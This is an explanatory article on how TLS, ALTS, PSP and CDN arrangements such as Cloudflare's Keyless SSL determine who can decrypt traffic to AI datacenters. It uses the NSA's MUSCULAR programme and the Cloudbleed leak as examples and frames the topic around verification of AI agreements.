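# Encryption in datacenter traffic and who holds the keys

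## How encrypted connections work and who can hold their keys

Encryption turns readable data (plaintext) into ciphertext, which only the holder of the right key can turn back. Most internet connections, including requests to AI services, use a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS) for this. A TLS connection protects data only between its two ends, but a request to an AI datacenter usually crosses several connections, with different keys and sometimes different owners. Some parts of the route may be unencrypted. Who can read the data, and who could later show it to others, therefore depends on where it is along the route. AI governance researchers study this because an agreement to limit AI would need inspectors, who would have to learn what a datacenter computes without seeing customers' data or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

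When someone types a question to a chatbot on a phone, the phone sends it over an encrypted connection using TLS. The owner of the Wi-Fi, the mobile carrier and other network companies along the route can see which addresses exchange traffic, when and how much, but they cannot read the question. The connection ends at a server that belongs to the AI service or to a company it has hired, often in a city near the user and far from the chips that run the model. Engineers call this endpoint TLS termination. The server decrypts the question there, so whoever runs the server can read everything the user sent.

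The question then travels to the datacenter and crosses the facility boundary, where the site's fibres leave the building or campus. According to Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated in April 2026, a person with access to those fibres could often read the question, because providers typically terminate TLS at their edge servers and traffic at the boundary is often already plaintext. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead states that modern operators encrypt all their internal transit, so packets reach the boundary router as ciphertext and a gateway inside the facility decrypts them. The two accounts need not contradict each other, because an operator that terminates the user's connection at the edge can open a second encrypted connection for the remaining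 leg, with its own keys at both ends. Early termination leaves plaintext at the boundary only if the operator does not do this, which has to be checked for each operator.

The question passes from the gateway to the datacenter's internal network, where unencrypted communication is not unusual, according to Cankaya and colleagues. A server converts the text into tokens (numbers that stand for fragments of words) and sends them to the accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model. Several accelerators often share the work over the accelerator fabric, the high-speed links that join them. Ordinary chips compute on plaintext, so the operator can in principle read the question in the machines' memory. The answer returns by the same route, typically in small pieces as the model produces them.

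Network engineers call traffic between a datacenter and the outside world north-south, and traffic between machines inside it east-west. North-south traffic includes the user's question, the answer, and the operator's remote logins and diagnostics. East-west traffic in an AI datacenter is mostly intermediate results that accelerators pass to one another, plus the weights and training data they load from storage.

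### The TLS 1.3 handshake

*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) specifies the current version of TLS and is a minor revision of a 2018 standard. Every connection begins with a handshake, in which the two ends agree on keys and the server proves its identity. They start exchanging the connection's data only after the handshake.

The phone, as the client, first sends a message with the protocol versions and ciphers it supports, a random number, and one or more key shares. A key share is the public half of a key pair that the phone has generated for this connection alone. In the classic form of the exchange, named after Diffie and Hellman, both sides use a public prime p and a public number g. The phone picks a secret number a and sends A = g^a mod p. The server picks a secret number b and replies with B = g^b mod p. The phone then computes B^a mod p and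 the server computes A^b mod p. Both results equal g^(ab) mod p, which is the shared secret. An eavesdropper sees A and B, but if p is large enough, nobody knows a practical way to compute the shared secret from them on an ordinary computer. In practice the exchange usually runs over an elliptic curve, which allows much shorter numbers. A key share on the common curve X25519 is 32 bytes long.

After these two messages both sides have the same secret, and they encrypt everything that follows. The phone hasn't yet verified who is at the other end, and an attacker in the middle could have substituted his own key shares. The server therefore sends its certificate, a document in which a certificate authority vouches that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name. It then sends a signature made with the matching certificate private key, the long-lived secret a server uses to prove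 its identity.

The signature covers a hash of the handshake messages up to that point. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data of any length. The same data always give the same hash, and nobody can in practice find two different inputs that share one. The hashed messages include both key shares, so the signature ties the server's identity to this exchange only, and the check fails if an attacker swaps a share. The server then sends a keyed checksum over the whole handshake, and the phone replies with its own. The phone normally presents no certificate, and a chatbot user logs in later, inside the encrypted connection. The server's signature does not cover anything sent after the handshake, so it is not evidence of what the user asked or what the model answered.

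The shared secret does not encrypt anything directly. Both sides feed it through a chain of hash-based functions, the key schedule. One function, here called Extract, mixes a new secret into the current state. Another, Derive, produces a secret for a single purpose, from the state, a label and a hash of the handshake messages so far. For a first connection, with names slightly shortened, the chain looks like this:

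```
early secret     = Extract(0, 0)
handshake secret = Extract(Derive(early secret, "derived"), shared secret)
    client handshake traffic secret   = Derive(handshake secret, "c hs traffic", both hellos)
    server handshake traffic secret   = Derive(handshake secret, "s hs traffic", both hellos)
main secret      = Extract(Derive(handshake secret, "derived"), 0)
    client application traffic secret = Derive(main secret, "c ap traffic", hellos to server's checksum)
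    server application traffic secret = Derive(main secret, "s ap traffic", hellos to server's checksum)
```

The "hellos" are the two opening messages that contain the key shares. TLS derives an encryption key and a starting value from each traffic secret. It combines the starting value with a counter so that it never encrypts two records in the same way. The handshake traffic secrets protect the certificate and the rest of the handshake, while the application traffic secrets protect the question and the answer.

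Each direction of a connection has its own secret, so a person who obtained only the server's application traffic secret could read what the server sent in a recorded connection but not what the client sent. On a long connection, either side can refresh its key by computing the next traffic secret from the current one. This computation cannot be reversed, so someone who learns a traffic secret can read that direction to the end of the connection but nothing sent before the refresh that produced the secret. By sharing a traffic secret, an operator can disclose one direction of a connection from a chosen starting point onward, but it cannot select individual messages.

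### Three kinds of key, and forward secrecy

News reports about companies that "hand over their keys" tend to blur the differences between three kinds of keys. The certificate private key stays on the server for months and is used for thousands or millions of connections, but in a full TLS 1.3 handshake the server uses it only to sign. The ephemeral private keys, the numbers a and b from the exchange above, exist for one handshake. Anyone with either of them and a recording of the connection can compute the shared secret, decrypt the rest of the handshake, and, with those messages, derive the application traffic secrets. The session keys are the traffic secrets and the encryption keys derived from them. Both ends have the same copies, which can decrypt only that connection.

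Suppose that someone records all traffic to a chatbot service for a year and then seizes the server's certificate private key. His recordings contain ciphertext and the values A and B in the clear. To decrypt the ciphertext he needs the shared secret, and the certificate private key does not help him because it isn't used to calculate that secret. Cryptographers call this property forward secrecy, meaning that a stolen or surrendered long-lived key does not decrypt past sessions. (Older versions of TLS also allowed a key exchange without forward secrecy, which TLS 1.3 removed.) The key does let him impersonate the server from then on. He still can't decrypt new connections merely by listening, but if he can place himself on the path between users and the service, he can intercept new connections, decrypt them and pass them along.

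To preserve forward secrecy, Rescorla requires endpoints to erase the ephemeral private keys, the shared secret and nearly everything derived from it. An endpoint that keeps these values has in effect created new long-lived keys, and their theft would expose old traffic. The 2026 revision also forbids clients and servers from using one key share for several connections, which the 2018 text permitted. But for compatibility with older software, it requires each side to tolerate a peer that still does so. A server that generated b once and used it all year would therefore still work, and its operator could use that single number to decrypt every one of those connections.

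Even endpoints that follow all the rules can have sessions without forward secrecy. After a full handshake, the server can give the phone a ticket, valid for at most seven days, for a secret that both derived from that connection. When the phone returns, it can combine this pre-shared secret with fresh key shares, which preserves forward secrecy. If the server agrees, it can instead use the pre-shared secret alone, but the new session then lacks forward secrecy. The phone can also save a round trip by sending data in its first message, before the server has contributed anything fresh. Only the pre-shared secret protects this early data, and Rescorla advises clients to assume that the data lacks forward secrecy unless they have outside knowledge of how the server treats its tickets.

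The protocol cannot force an endpoint to delete its session secrets. A server can write them to a file, called a key log, and anyone who has both the key log and a recording of the ciphertext can read the traffic years later. Cankaya makes the same point about links inside a datacenter. When operators encrypt these links without special hardware protection, the host typically has the session keys and can store them, then share them after the session ends. An operator can therefore open its past traffic to an inspector only if it planned ahead and kept its session secrets. Once it has erased them, it cannot decrypt the traffic even under a court order. The certificate private key, which is what people usually mean by "the keys", is close to useless for decrypting a recorded TLS 1.3 session.

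An observer without keys can still see how much data passes over a TLS connection and when. Rescorla notes that guessing content from length and timing is easiest when there are few possible messages, as with a video server that has a fixed catalogue, but that it also gives usable information in more complicated cases. A chatbot that streams its answer token by token would plausibly reveal roughly how long the answer is. Applications can add padding to make such guesses harder, but this increases traffic and causes some delay.

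### Layers of encryption

TLS protects a connection between two programs. Operators can also encrypt lower down, at the level of a single cable or the network, or higher up, in the message itself. Where they encrypt determines which machines along the way can read the plaintext.

| Layer | Stretch it protects | Who normally holds the keys | Where it comes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link (MACsec) | One link between two neighbouring devices | The operator of those devices | In the switch or router at each end |
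| Network (IPsec) | The path between two gateways or computers | The operators of the two endpoints | At the receiving gateway or computer |
| Connection (TLS) | Two programs, such as an app and a web server | The client and whoever runs the terminating server | At TLS termination |
| Application message | The sending program to the intended recipient | The sender and the recipient | In the recipient's software |

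MACsec encrypts each Ethernet frame, the unit in which neighbouring devices exchange data. It protects against someone who taps the fibre but not against someone who controls the switch. The network's operator commonly installs a shared long-lived key on the two devices, which use it to distribute the short-lived keys that encrypt the frames. Anyone who has the long-lived key and has recorded the set-up messages can usually recover the short-lived keys, so MACsec in this configuration lacks the forward secrecy of TLS 1.3.

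IPsec encrypts individual packets, and the routers between the two gateways forward them without being able to decrypt them. In tunnel mode it also encrypts the original addresses, so an observer on the fibre sees only that one gateway is sending data to another. Organisations often use IPsec to join two of their sites over lines that somebody else owns.

Encryption layers can be nested. A question to a chatbot might cross a fibre between two cities encrypted with TLS, then IPsec, then MACsec. A router that removes the MACsec layer finds an IPsec packet, so the router's owner still cannot read the question. But if the operator has already terminated TLS and relies on MACsec alone for the long-distance leg, every router on that leg briefly holds the question in plaintext. Calling a link "encrypted" is therefore not very informative without naming the layer and the machine where that layer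 ends.

Encrypting the application message is the strongest of these arrangements against intermediaries, because a company that terminates TLS along the way finds only more ciphertext. Messaging apps also use it to keep the operator out, which is possible because the operator only has to deliver the messages. A chatbot service has to run a model on the words, so the recipient is a machine in the datacenter, which has to decrypt the message.

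### Inspection, and data in use

Writers on AI agreements call the datacenter operator the prover and the outside party the verifier. The prover has to show that its declarations about the use of its machines are true, and the verifier checks them. A verifier could learn about the traffic through a network tap, a device that copies what passes over a link. A passive tap splits off a little of the light in a fibre and otherwise leaves the connection alone. An active tap receives the traffic and sends it on again, so it can alter the traffic. Either kind copies whatever is on the link at that point, which may be plaintext or may still be under several layers of encryption.

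The verifier can check traffic without receiving its contents. In the arrangement that Cankaya and colleagues propose, the tap sends the verifier only hashes of the traffic, and the prover stores the data. If the verifier later challenges a hash, the prover has to produce matching data, which a separate, trusted facility examines. If the tap is on an encrypted link, the prover also has to keep the session keys, because a matching hash would show only that the ciphertext is the one that crossed the wire. Someone would still have to decrypt it to learn anything about the datacenter's work.

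All the layers in the table concern data in transit, which is data moving between machines. Encryption at rest protects stored data, such as saved conversations or model weights on a disk, mainly against somebody who steals the disk or copies the files without the key. Data in use is data in a processor and its working memory during a computation. Ordinary servers hold this data as plaintext, even if it is encrypted before and afterwards, and an administrator with enough access can read it.

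A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, is an isolated area of a machine that even the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. The hardware often isolates this area by encrypting its memory with keys that never leave the chip. The user then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator.

Attestation lets a remote user check whether such an enclave exists and what runs in it. The hardware signs a report containing hashes of the running code and firmware, using a key certified by the manufacturer. The user's software compares these hashes with the ones it expects before it sends any data.

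If TLS terminates inside an enclave, the session keys are also inside it, and the datacenter operator does not have them. Cankaya regards this as the one case in which the operator cannot simply retain the keys for a verifier. When the enclave generates short-lived keys and discards them at the end of the session, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can recover them.

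## Google's network: where encryption ends between the user and the server

In late October 2013, Barton Gellman and Ashkan Soltani reported in the Washington Post that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying traffic from the fibres between Google's datacenters and between Yahoo's, under a programme code-named MUSCULAR. Their story, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *The Washington Post*, drew on documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden and on interviews with officials. According to an internal NSA accounting from January 2013, the programme had sent 181,280,466 new records to the agency's headquarters in the preceding 30 days. These included metadata (who had written to whom, and when) as well as text, audio and video.

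Google and Yahoo sent large amounts of user data over these fibres because they kept copies in several places to protect against data loss and slow service. Yahoo's internal network sometimes transmitted entire email archives from one datacenter to another. The agencies got this data through a cable or switch at an unnamed telecommunications provider, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google 'outraged' by NSA targeting of international data centers*. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, responded that his agency had no access to Google's or Yahoo's servers. His statement is compatible with the story, since copying data from a cable doesn't require access to a server. The NSA also denied that it collected vast quantities of Americans' data in this way.

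For much of the traffic, the agencies did not need any keys either. In 2010 Google began encrypting all connections between its email users and its servers, but this encryption ended at the edge of Google's network. Common Dreams' *'I Hope You Publish This'* (2013) describes an NSA sketch of where the public internet meets Google's cloud, with a smiley face and a handwritten note that encryption is "added and removed here!" The Los Angeles Times' *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo* (2013) explained that, beyond that point, the companies did not encrypt everything they sent between datacenters. MUSCULAR was in effect a network tap installed outside the facility boundary without the operator's consent, and it collected plaintext because TLS had already terminated.

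Google approved a plan in 2012 to encrypt the traffic between its datacenters and accelerated it in June 2013, according to The Japan Times' *Google races to keep out government spies* (2013), which was published several weeks before the public learned of MUSCULAR. The Snowden Archive's *MUSCULAR* (2013) dates an NSA slide on the programme's then-current efforts against Google to 28 February 2013, between those two decisions. After the disclosure, the Google engineer Mike Hearn wrote that the traffic in the leaked slides "is now all encrypted", as iTnews' *Google blocks NSA by encrypting data on fibre links* reported.

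The new encryption protected data only from people tapping the fibre. Google could still read and disclose it, because Google owns the machines at both ends of its internal links and therefore holds the keys. HeraldNet's *Google tries to thwart Internet spying* pointed out that the encryption did not change Google's duty to comply with court orders. The NSA was already legally compelling Google to hand over data under a separate programme, PRISM.

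### From the user to the Google Front End

Google describes its current practice in a document on encryption in transit, written for its cloud customers' security staff. The document has a December 2017 edition, Google (2017), and a current edition, last updated in April 2025. Both are Google's own account of its network, with enough detail to trace a request from a user's phone to the machine that answers it. The differences between them show how Google's policy has changed.

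The request first reaches a Google Front End (GFE). These servers, located around the world, accept incoming connections, absorb attacks meant to flood a service with traffic, and distribute the remaining requests across Google's machines. TLS terminates at the GFE, which negotiates keys with forward secrecy if the user's software supports it and otherwise uses the strongest legacy method available.

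The GFE also needs the certificate's private key, which Google holds for its own services. A company that runs an application on Google's cloud behind one of Google's load balancers can let Google manage the certificate or supply its own. Either way, the GFE terminates the connection, so Google has access to the plaintext. To terminate TLS in its own software, the company can have users connect directly to the external address of its virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. Google's network then carries ciphertext all the way to the VM, and the company is responsible for the encryption.

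In 2017 Google limited its TLS certificates to a lifetime of about three months and replaced them about every two weeks. It replaced ticket keys, which encrypt the tickets that returning users present, at least once a day and expired them everywhere after three days. The stricter schedule for ticket keys makes sense because one stolen key can expose many recorded sessions at once if they relied on a ticket without a fresh key exchange.

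### How ALTS authenticates services

The GFE then passes the request to the service that will handle it, and that service may call several others. These calls are remote procedure calls (RPCs), in which one program sends a task to a program on another machine and waits for the result. Google's systems made on the order of ten billion RPCs per second in 2017. Google protects RPCs with its own protocol, Application Layer Transport Security (ALTS), which it began developing in 2007 because the TLS of the time came bundled with old protocol versions that Google considered too weak.

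Unlike a TLS certificate, which identifies a domain name, an ALTS certificate identifies a workload, such as "the production version of the mail service", regardless of which machine runs it. Google can therefore move the program to another machine, or start a thousand copies of it, without changing the identity that other services expect. Both sides present certificates, so each can check which service the other is and refuse the call. For example, a production service can reject calls from the development version of another service.

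Google's *Application Layer Transport Security* (2017) describes the chain of trust behind these certificates. Every Google machine comes with the public key of a central Signing Service. The Signing Service certifies master certificates, whose private keys sign the short-lived handshake certificates that services use. Workloads get their handshake certificates from the Borgmaster, which controls a group of machines. When somebody asks it to start a program, it checks that the person may run programs under the requested identity, issues a handshake certificate and its matching private key, and sends both to the chosen machine over an ALTS connection. It reissues the certificates of all running workloads about every two days.

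Besides verifying a certificate's signature, each machine checks its local list of revoked certificates and a policy file that lists which issuers may issue certificates for which kinds of identity. Suppose an employee obtains a correctly signed certificate that names her as the issuer and "network administrator" as the identity. The machine she contacts ends the handshake because the policy doesn't allow her to issue certificates for that identity.

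The handshake uses the same Diffie-Hellman exchange as TLS 1.3, but in the 2017 version the two sides do not pick fresh secret numbers for each connection. The public values stand in the certificates themselves, and both sides reuse them until the certificates change:

```
client's certificate contains  A = g^a     (the client keeps a)
server's certificate contains  B = g^b     (the server keeps b)
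both sides compute             g^(ab)
session secrets              = Derive(g^(ab), handshake messages)
```

The session secrets include a key for the data, a secret for resuming the session later, and a secret for authentication. Each side uses the authentication secret to compute a keyed checksum over a fixed string and sends the checksum to the other. Only a party that knows a or b can compute g^(ab), so a correct checksum shows that the sender holds the private key belonging to its certificate, and neither side needs to sign the handshake.

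ALTS supports forward secrecy but did not enable it by default in 2017. Google relied on replacing certificates frequently instead. Someone who recorded a workload's traffic and later obtained its private key could decrypt every session in which the workload had used that key, about two days' worth, because ALTS does not encrypt its handshake messages and the recording would contain everything else needed. This would make it easier for an operator to decrypt its internal traffic for an inspector later, since it could archive one private key per workload every two days instead of logging secrets for each connection.

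It is uncertain whether this still works. In its current document, Google describes a handshake that combines an elliptic-curve exchange with ML-KEM, a method designed to resist quantum computers, but does not say whether forward secrecy is now the default.

ALTS can either encrypt a session's data and attach a tag, a keyed checksum that reveals any alteration, or send the data as plaintext with only the tag. The second mode stops an intruder from changing or injecting messages, but not from reading them. The tag also wouldn't help an inspector much, because both ends hold the key that produces it. In Google's network both ends belong to the company, so it could compute a valid tag for a message that no machine ever sent.

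### How PSP derives its keys

Encrypting all of this in software takes a lot of computing at Google's size, about 0.7% of its entire processing power according to *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source* (Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh, 2022). Google wanted network cards to do this work with a separate key for each connection, because many tenants share its machines. A card would therefore have to handle millions of live connections and 100,000 new ones per second. IPsec cards usually store the state of every connection in a table. For ten million connections, at 256 bytes in each direction, that table would take about 5 gigabytes, far more than such cards can affordably hold. TLS tied the card's work too closely to the operating system's, and it did not support all the transport protocols that Google uses.

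Google's answer was the PSP Security Protocol (the P stands for PSP, so the name contains itself). Its main idea is that the receiving card stores no keys for individual connections, because it can compute each one when a packet arrives:

```
receiving key of a connection = Derive(device key, index number in the packet header)
```

The device key is a random secret that the card generates. When two machines set up a connection, the receiver's card assigns the connection an index number and derives an encryption key from that number and its device key. The receiver passes the number and the derived key to the sender, which uses the key for everything it sends on that connection. Traffic in the other direction uses a key derived from the other machine's device key. Each packet carries its index number unencrypted at the front. When a packet arrives, the receiver's card derives the same key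 again from the number and its device key, decrypts the packet and passes the plaintext to the host. A card therefore needs the same small amount of memory for ten connections as for ten million. Only the sender has to keep a key for each connection, and it can store the keys in the machine's ordinary memory and supply the right one to the card with each outgoing packet.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*, the device key must be impossible to read out of the card's hardware, and operators usually replace it daily. The card keeps the previous device key so that existing connections continue to work, and one bit in the packet header indicates which key applies. Programs must set up their connections again before the next replacement, when the card discards the older key.

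The operator cannot export the device key but doesn't need to, because the derived keys pass through the software of both machines, where the operator can copy them into a key log. Some cards will also compute the key for any index number the host requests, so the host can recover a recorded connection's key as long as the card still has the device key it was derived from. If the operator has done neither before the card discards that device key, it cannot decrypt the recording afterwards.

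PSP does not specify how the two machines agree on a connection or deliver the derived keys to each other. At Google, ALTS handles identities and key agreement, and it uses PSP for the encryption wherever the machines have suitable cards. Google published the specification and a software version in 2022, hoping PSP would become a standard. Linux now supports it on machines with suitable cards for TCP connections, the type that carries most web traffic. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh reported that the cards were saving Google 0.5% of its processing power, which is most of what encryption had used.

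PSP leaves more of each packet unencrypted than a TLS user might expect. Each packet starts with its original network addresses, unencrypted. The operator can also choose where in the packet encryption begins, leaving part of the inner header readable but protected against alteration. Google values this feature because engineers can use it to sample packets in the network and attribute traffic to applications. An inspector with a network tap could presumably do some of this without keys, but would need Google's help to learn which application an address or port number belongs to.

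### The physical-boundary rule

Until at least 2017, whether Google encrypted an RPC depended on where it was going. Google defined a physical boundary as the barrier around a space that it controls, or that someone controls for it, and where it can enforce strict security. If a connection crossed this kind of boundary and ran over the long-distance network, ALTS encrypted it automatically, whatever the two services had chosen. If it stayed inside, the default was plaintext with an authentication tag. Google wrote that data within the boundary was "generally authenticated, but may not be encrypted by default".

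Google reasoned that few employees could get near the hardware in its datacenters, while nobody could guard thousands of kilometres of fibre. MUSCULAR fits this reasoning, since the agencies had targeted the fibre. Services with unusually sensitive data could also require encryption inside the datacenter, as Google's internal key management service did. Google already made an exception for customers' VMs, encrypting traffic between their internal addresses regardless of where the VMs were.

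The current document no longer has the passage on physical boundaries. The rule has turned around: Google now "encrypts customer data in transit within Google's networks, unless described otherwise", and then lists the exceptions. The change is older than the document, because Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh wrote in May 2022 that Google was using PSP within its datacenters as well as between them, and that it encrypted almost all data in transit. The separate paper on ALTS, however, is still on Google's website with its text of December 2017, including the plaintext mode for connections inside one boundary. A reader who finds only that paper will get an outdated picture. (The mode itself may well still exist in the software. The newer document is about what Google does with its customers' data.)

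Two of the exceptions concern AI datacenters. The high-speed links between accelerators, called ICI for Google's chips and NVLink for Nvidia's, are separate from the networks the document describes, so its promise of encryption does not cover them. Google also does not automatically encrypt traffic between VMs that address each other by their external addresses, even when that traffic stays on its production network, so customers who want it encrypted have to set that up themselves.

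Another gap is that the explicit commitment to encryption covers only "customer data" in the cloud business, while Google also trains and runs its own models. An inspector trying to learn what a Google datacenter had been used for would care about that work at least as much as about the customers' work. According to the document, Google's infrastructure uses PSP within and between its datacenters, which suggests that traffic from Google's own models is mostly encrypted too.

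### What a fibre at the boundary carries

Someone who tapped a fibre at the boundary of a Google datacenter today should therefore see mostly ciphertext. If the GFE is inside the building, the fibre carries the user's TLS connection. If the GFE is elsewhere, TLS has already ended, but the request arrives encrypted with ALTS or PSP. For Google, at least, this supports Cankaya and colleagues' view that modern operators encrypt their internal transit. Their other account, in which TLS ends early and leaves plaintext at the boundary, matches Google's network as the NSA found it, before Google added encryption in 2013.

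Large customers can rent a direct line from their own premises into Google's network. In 2017, Google did not encrypt these lines by default and told customers to add a protocol such as TLS. The current document does not cover these lines and refers customers to separate guidance on MACsec and IPsec. A customer who adds no encryption to an unprotected line would send plaintext across the boundary, as would a VM that exchanges data with the internet without TLS.

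Google decrypts requests at several points rather than at a single gateway at the entrance to the building. The GFE decrypts the user's connection and encrypts the request again before sending it on. After that, the network card or software of each receiving machine decrypts it. A tap on the cable between two racks would therefore capture ciphertext, just like a tap at the boundary, which complicates any plan to place a tap behind the gateway.

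Without such a tap, an inspector needs keys, and he is in a weaker position on the internal links than on the link to the user. On a TLS connection, the user's device also has the session keys, so the user could confirm or contradict what Google discloses. On the links behind the GFE, Google holds every key. It could save them and decrypt its recorded traffic, but no outsider has copies of the keys to check the result.

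| Stretch | Encrypted? | Protocol | Who holds the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to Google Front End | Yes, if the user's software supports it | TLS (or QUIC, a newer transport that includes TLS) | The user's device and Google |
| User directly to a customer's VM | Only if the customer sets it up | The customer's choice, usually TLS | The user's device and the customer |
| Google Front End to a Google service, or service to service, between facilities | Yes | ALTS, with PSP where the cards support it | Google, at both ends |
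| The same calls inside one facility | Yes for customer data in the current document; in 2017 often only authenticated | ALTS, with PSP where the cards support it | Google, at both ends |
| VM to VM, internal addresses | Yes | Encryption at the network layer, with keys agreed over ALTS | Google's host machines |
| VM to VM, external addresses | Not automatically | The customer's choice | The customer, if anyone |
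| Customer's premises to Google over a rented direct line | Not by default in 2017 | The customer's choice, such as TLS or IPsec | Depends on the protocol and where it ends |
| Accelerator to accelerator (ICI, NVLink) | Outside Google's stated commitment | None stated | None stated |

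## Cloudflare's Keyless SSL: an edge company that decrypts without the site's private key

Google terminates its users' TLS connections on its own machines. But few organisations have servers in dozens of countries, so many hire a content delivery network (CDN) that does. A visitor to a customer's site connects to the CDN's nearest server, called the edge, and the CDN fetches whatever it cannot supply from the customer's own server, called the origin. The site loads faster because most messages travel a short distance, and the CDN can filter out attacks before they reach the origin. The edge needs plaintext to store pages or inspect requests, so TLS terminates on the CDN's machines and a second connection carries the request to the origin.

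OpenAI and Anthropic both list Cloudflare, a large CDN, as a subprocessor, an outside company that handles customer data on their behalf. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026) names Cloudflare as the CDN provider for ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Business and for the API, with processing in the datacenter closest to the user. OpenAI's *Sub-processor List* (2025) has a similar entry. An older copy of Anthropic's *Subprocessor List* describes Cloudflare only as "cloud infrastructure", but a 2026 copy kept by the tracking site ConductAtlas lists it under "Traffic Routing (CDN)" for all of Anthropic's products.

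None of these lists states where TLS ends or who holds the certificate's private key. TLS probably ends at Cloudflare's edge, because Cloudflare's ordinary service works that way, but the lists do not prove it. OpenAI's list also covers only its business customers' data, so it does not show how the consumer version of ChatGPT is set up.

### How Keyless SSL splits the handshake

Cloudflare's standard service needs a copy of the site's certificate private key. Cloudflare's support page *Keyless SSL* explains that some customers cannot share theirs for technical or policy reasons. (SSL was the predecessor of TLS, and people still use the name.) Cloudflare's *Announcing Keyless SSL™* describes how an engineer built a crude overnight prototype that terminated connections without the key. The company then spent two years making it secure and fast, and launched it in 2014.

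The design relies on the fact that a server uses its certificate private key only once per handshake. Sullivan, in *Keyless SSL*, described how Cloudflare moves this single operation to a key server on the customer's premises and does everything else at the edge. With a Diffie-Hellman exchange in the TLS of that time, the steps were:

1. The visitor's browser sends the edge a random number and the name of the site it wants.
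2. The edge picks a fresh secret number b, computes g^b and asks the key server to sign the handshake data, which include g^b.
3. The key server signs them with the certificate private key and returns the signature.
4. The edge sends the certificate, g^b and the signature to the browser, which checks them and replies with g^a.
5. The browser and the edge both compute g^(ab) and derive the session keys from it.

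The key server never has b or g^(ab), so it cannot derive the session keys. Cloudflare has the session keys and can read all the traffic they encrypt, but it needs the customer's help to complete a new full handshake in the site's name. Cloudflare's *Keyless SSL*, the current product page, confirms that the company has to "decrypt, inspect, and re-encrypt traffic" on its way to the origin. The customer then reads the same requests at the origin, using the keys of the second connection. The same division of keys works with TLS 1.3, though the messages come in a different order.

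In the older key exchange without forward secrecy, the key server learned the secret. The browser chose the secret, encrypted it with the certificate's public key and sent it to the edge, and the key server decrypted it.

A key server that signs for anyone who contacts it would be almost as dangerous as a stolen key, so Cloudflare's edge and the key server authenticate each other with certificates. The customer can also block connections from other addresses. Two security firms, iSEC Partners and Matasano Security, audited the system and found it as secure as running SSL on the customer's own premises. Their finding can apply only to the key and the handshake, because Cloudflare would not see the traffic of a site that terminated TLS itself.

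Keyless SSL adds a trip to the key server, but it can still require fewer long-distance round trips than a direct connection. If a visitor in San Francisco opens a site in London directly, the handshake takes two round trips between the cities. With Keyless SSL, it takes only one, to request a signature from the key server in London.

The edge can resume returning visitors' earlier sessions without the key server. According to Sullivan, Cloudflare generated a new ticket key every hour, copied it to all its edge machines and deleted it after 96 hours by default. If a customer switched off its key server, new full handshakes would stop at once, but Cloudflare could keep resuming sessions for up to four days. Until it deleted the ticket keys, Cloudflare could also have decrypted recordings of sessions that used tickets, because a ticket at that time contained the session key, encrypted with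 the ticket key, and the server sent it before the encrypted part of the connection began.

A CDN in front of an AI service could be a second source for an inspector. It has seen the questions and answers in plaintext, so if it kept a copy of them or the session keys, it could confirm or contradict what the developer disclosed. But a CDN does not see training runs or the developer's use of its own models inside the datacenter. If the CDN is outside the facility, the fibre at the boundary carries the connection between the CDN and the developer. Those two hold the keys to that connection, and the user does not.

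### Delegated credentials and regional key storage

Keyless SSL makes the site depend on the customer's key server, which has to answer whenever a new visitor arrives. Barnes, Iyengar and colleagues (2023), in *Delegated Credentials for TLS and DTLS*, specified an alternative that avoids this. The CDN gets a key pair of its own, and the certificate's owner signs a short statement, the delegated credential, with the public half and an expiry time. The browser then checks a chain of three signatures:

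```
certificate authority     signs  the certificate (domain name, owner's public key)
owner's certificate key   signs  the delegated credential (CDN's public key, expiry time)
CDN's credential key      signs  the handshake
```

The CDN can now complete handshakes without contacting anyone. By default, browsers reject a credential with more than seven days left before it expires. Someone who steals the credential's private key can impersonate the site until the credential expires, but can't create a new one. The owner can't cancel a credential early without revoking the certificate, so Barnes and colleagues advise against giving credentials to an untrusted party. The method works only with TLS 1.3 or later, and only if the browser supports it and the certificate explicitly permits it.

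Another variant limits where the key is stored. Cloudflare's support page lists Keyless SSL in the company's Data Localization Suite, a set of features for customers who care where their data are handled. The signing machine does not have to be on the customer's premises, so a CDN could keep the key in its own datacenters in one region, and its edge servers elsewhere could request signatures from there. The key would stay in the region, but an edge server on another continent would still derive the session keys and read the traffic.

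| Arrangement | Who has the certificate private key | Who can read the visitor's traffic | How the customer can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard service | The customer and the CDN | The CDN, then the customer | Revoke the certificate |
| Keyless SSL | The customer | The CDN, then the customer | Switch off the key server and wait for resumable sessions to expire |
| Delegated credential | The customer; the CDN has its own short-lived key | The CDN, then the customer | Stop issuing credentials and wait up to seven days, or revoke the certificate |

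### Cloudbleed: plaintext leaks from the edge

In February 2017 Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, noticed fragments of strangers' data at the end of some web pages that had passed through Cloudflare. Cloudflare (2017) traced the bug, which became known as Cloudbleed, to a program that altered pages on their way to visitors, for example to hide email addresses from spammers. The program stopped only if its position exactly equalled the end of the page. When a page finished with a broken tag, the program skipped past that position, continued into the neighbouring memory, and added what it read there to the page.

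That memory held other customers' requests, which the edge had already decrypted. They included cookies, login tokens, pieces of submitted forms and the contents of API calls. A customer could be affected just by sharing a machine with a page that triggered the bug, even if it had no broken pages and used none of the features involved.

Customers' certificate private keys did not leak, because Cloudflare terminated TLS in a separate process with its own memory. Keyless SSL would have made no difference, because it protects only those keys. The leak did expose a key that Cloudflare used to encrypt traffic between its own machines. Cloudflare had decided in 2013 to encrypt all such connections, even within a rack, because of the same surveillance concerns that followed MUSCULAR.

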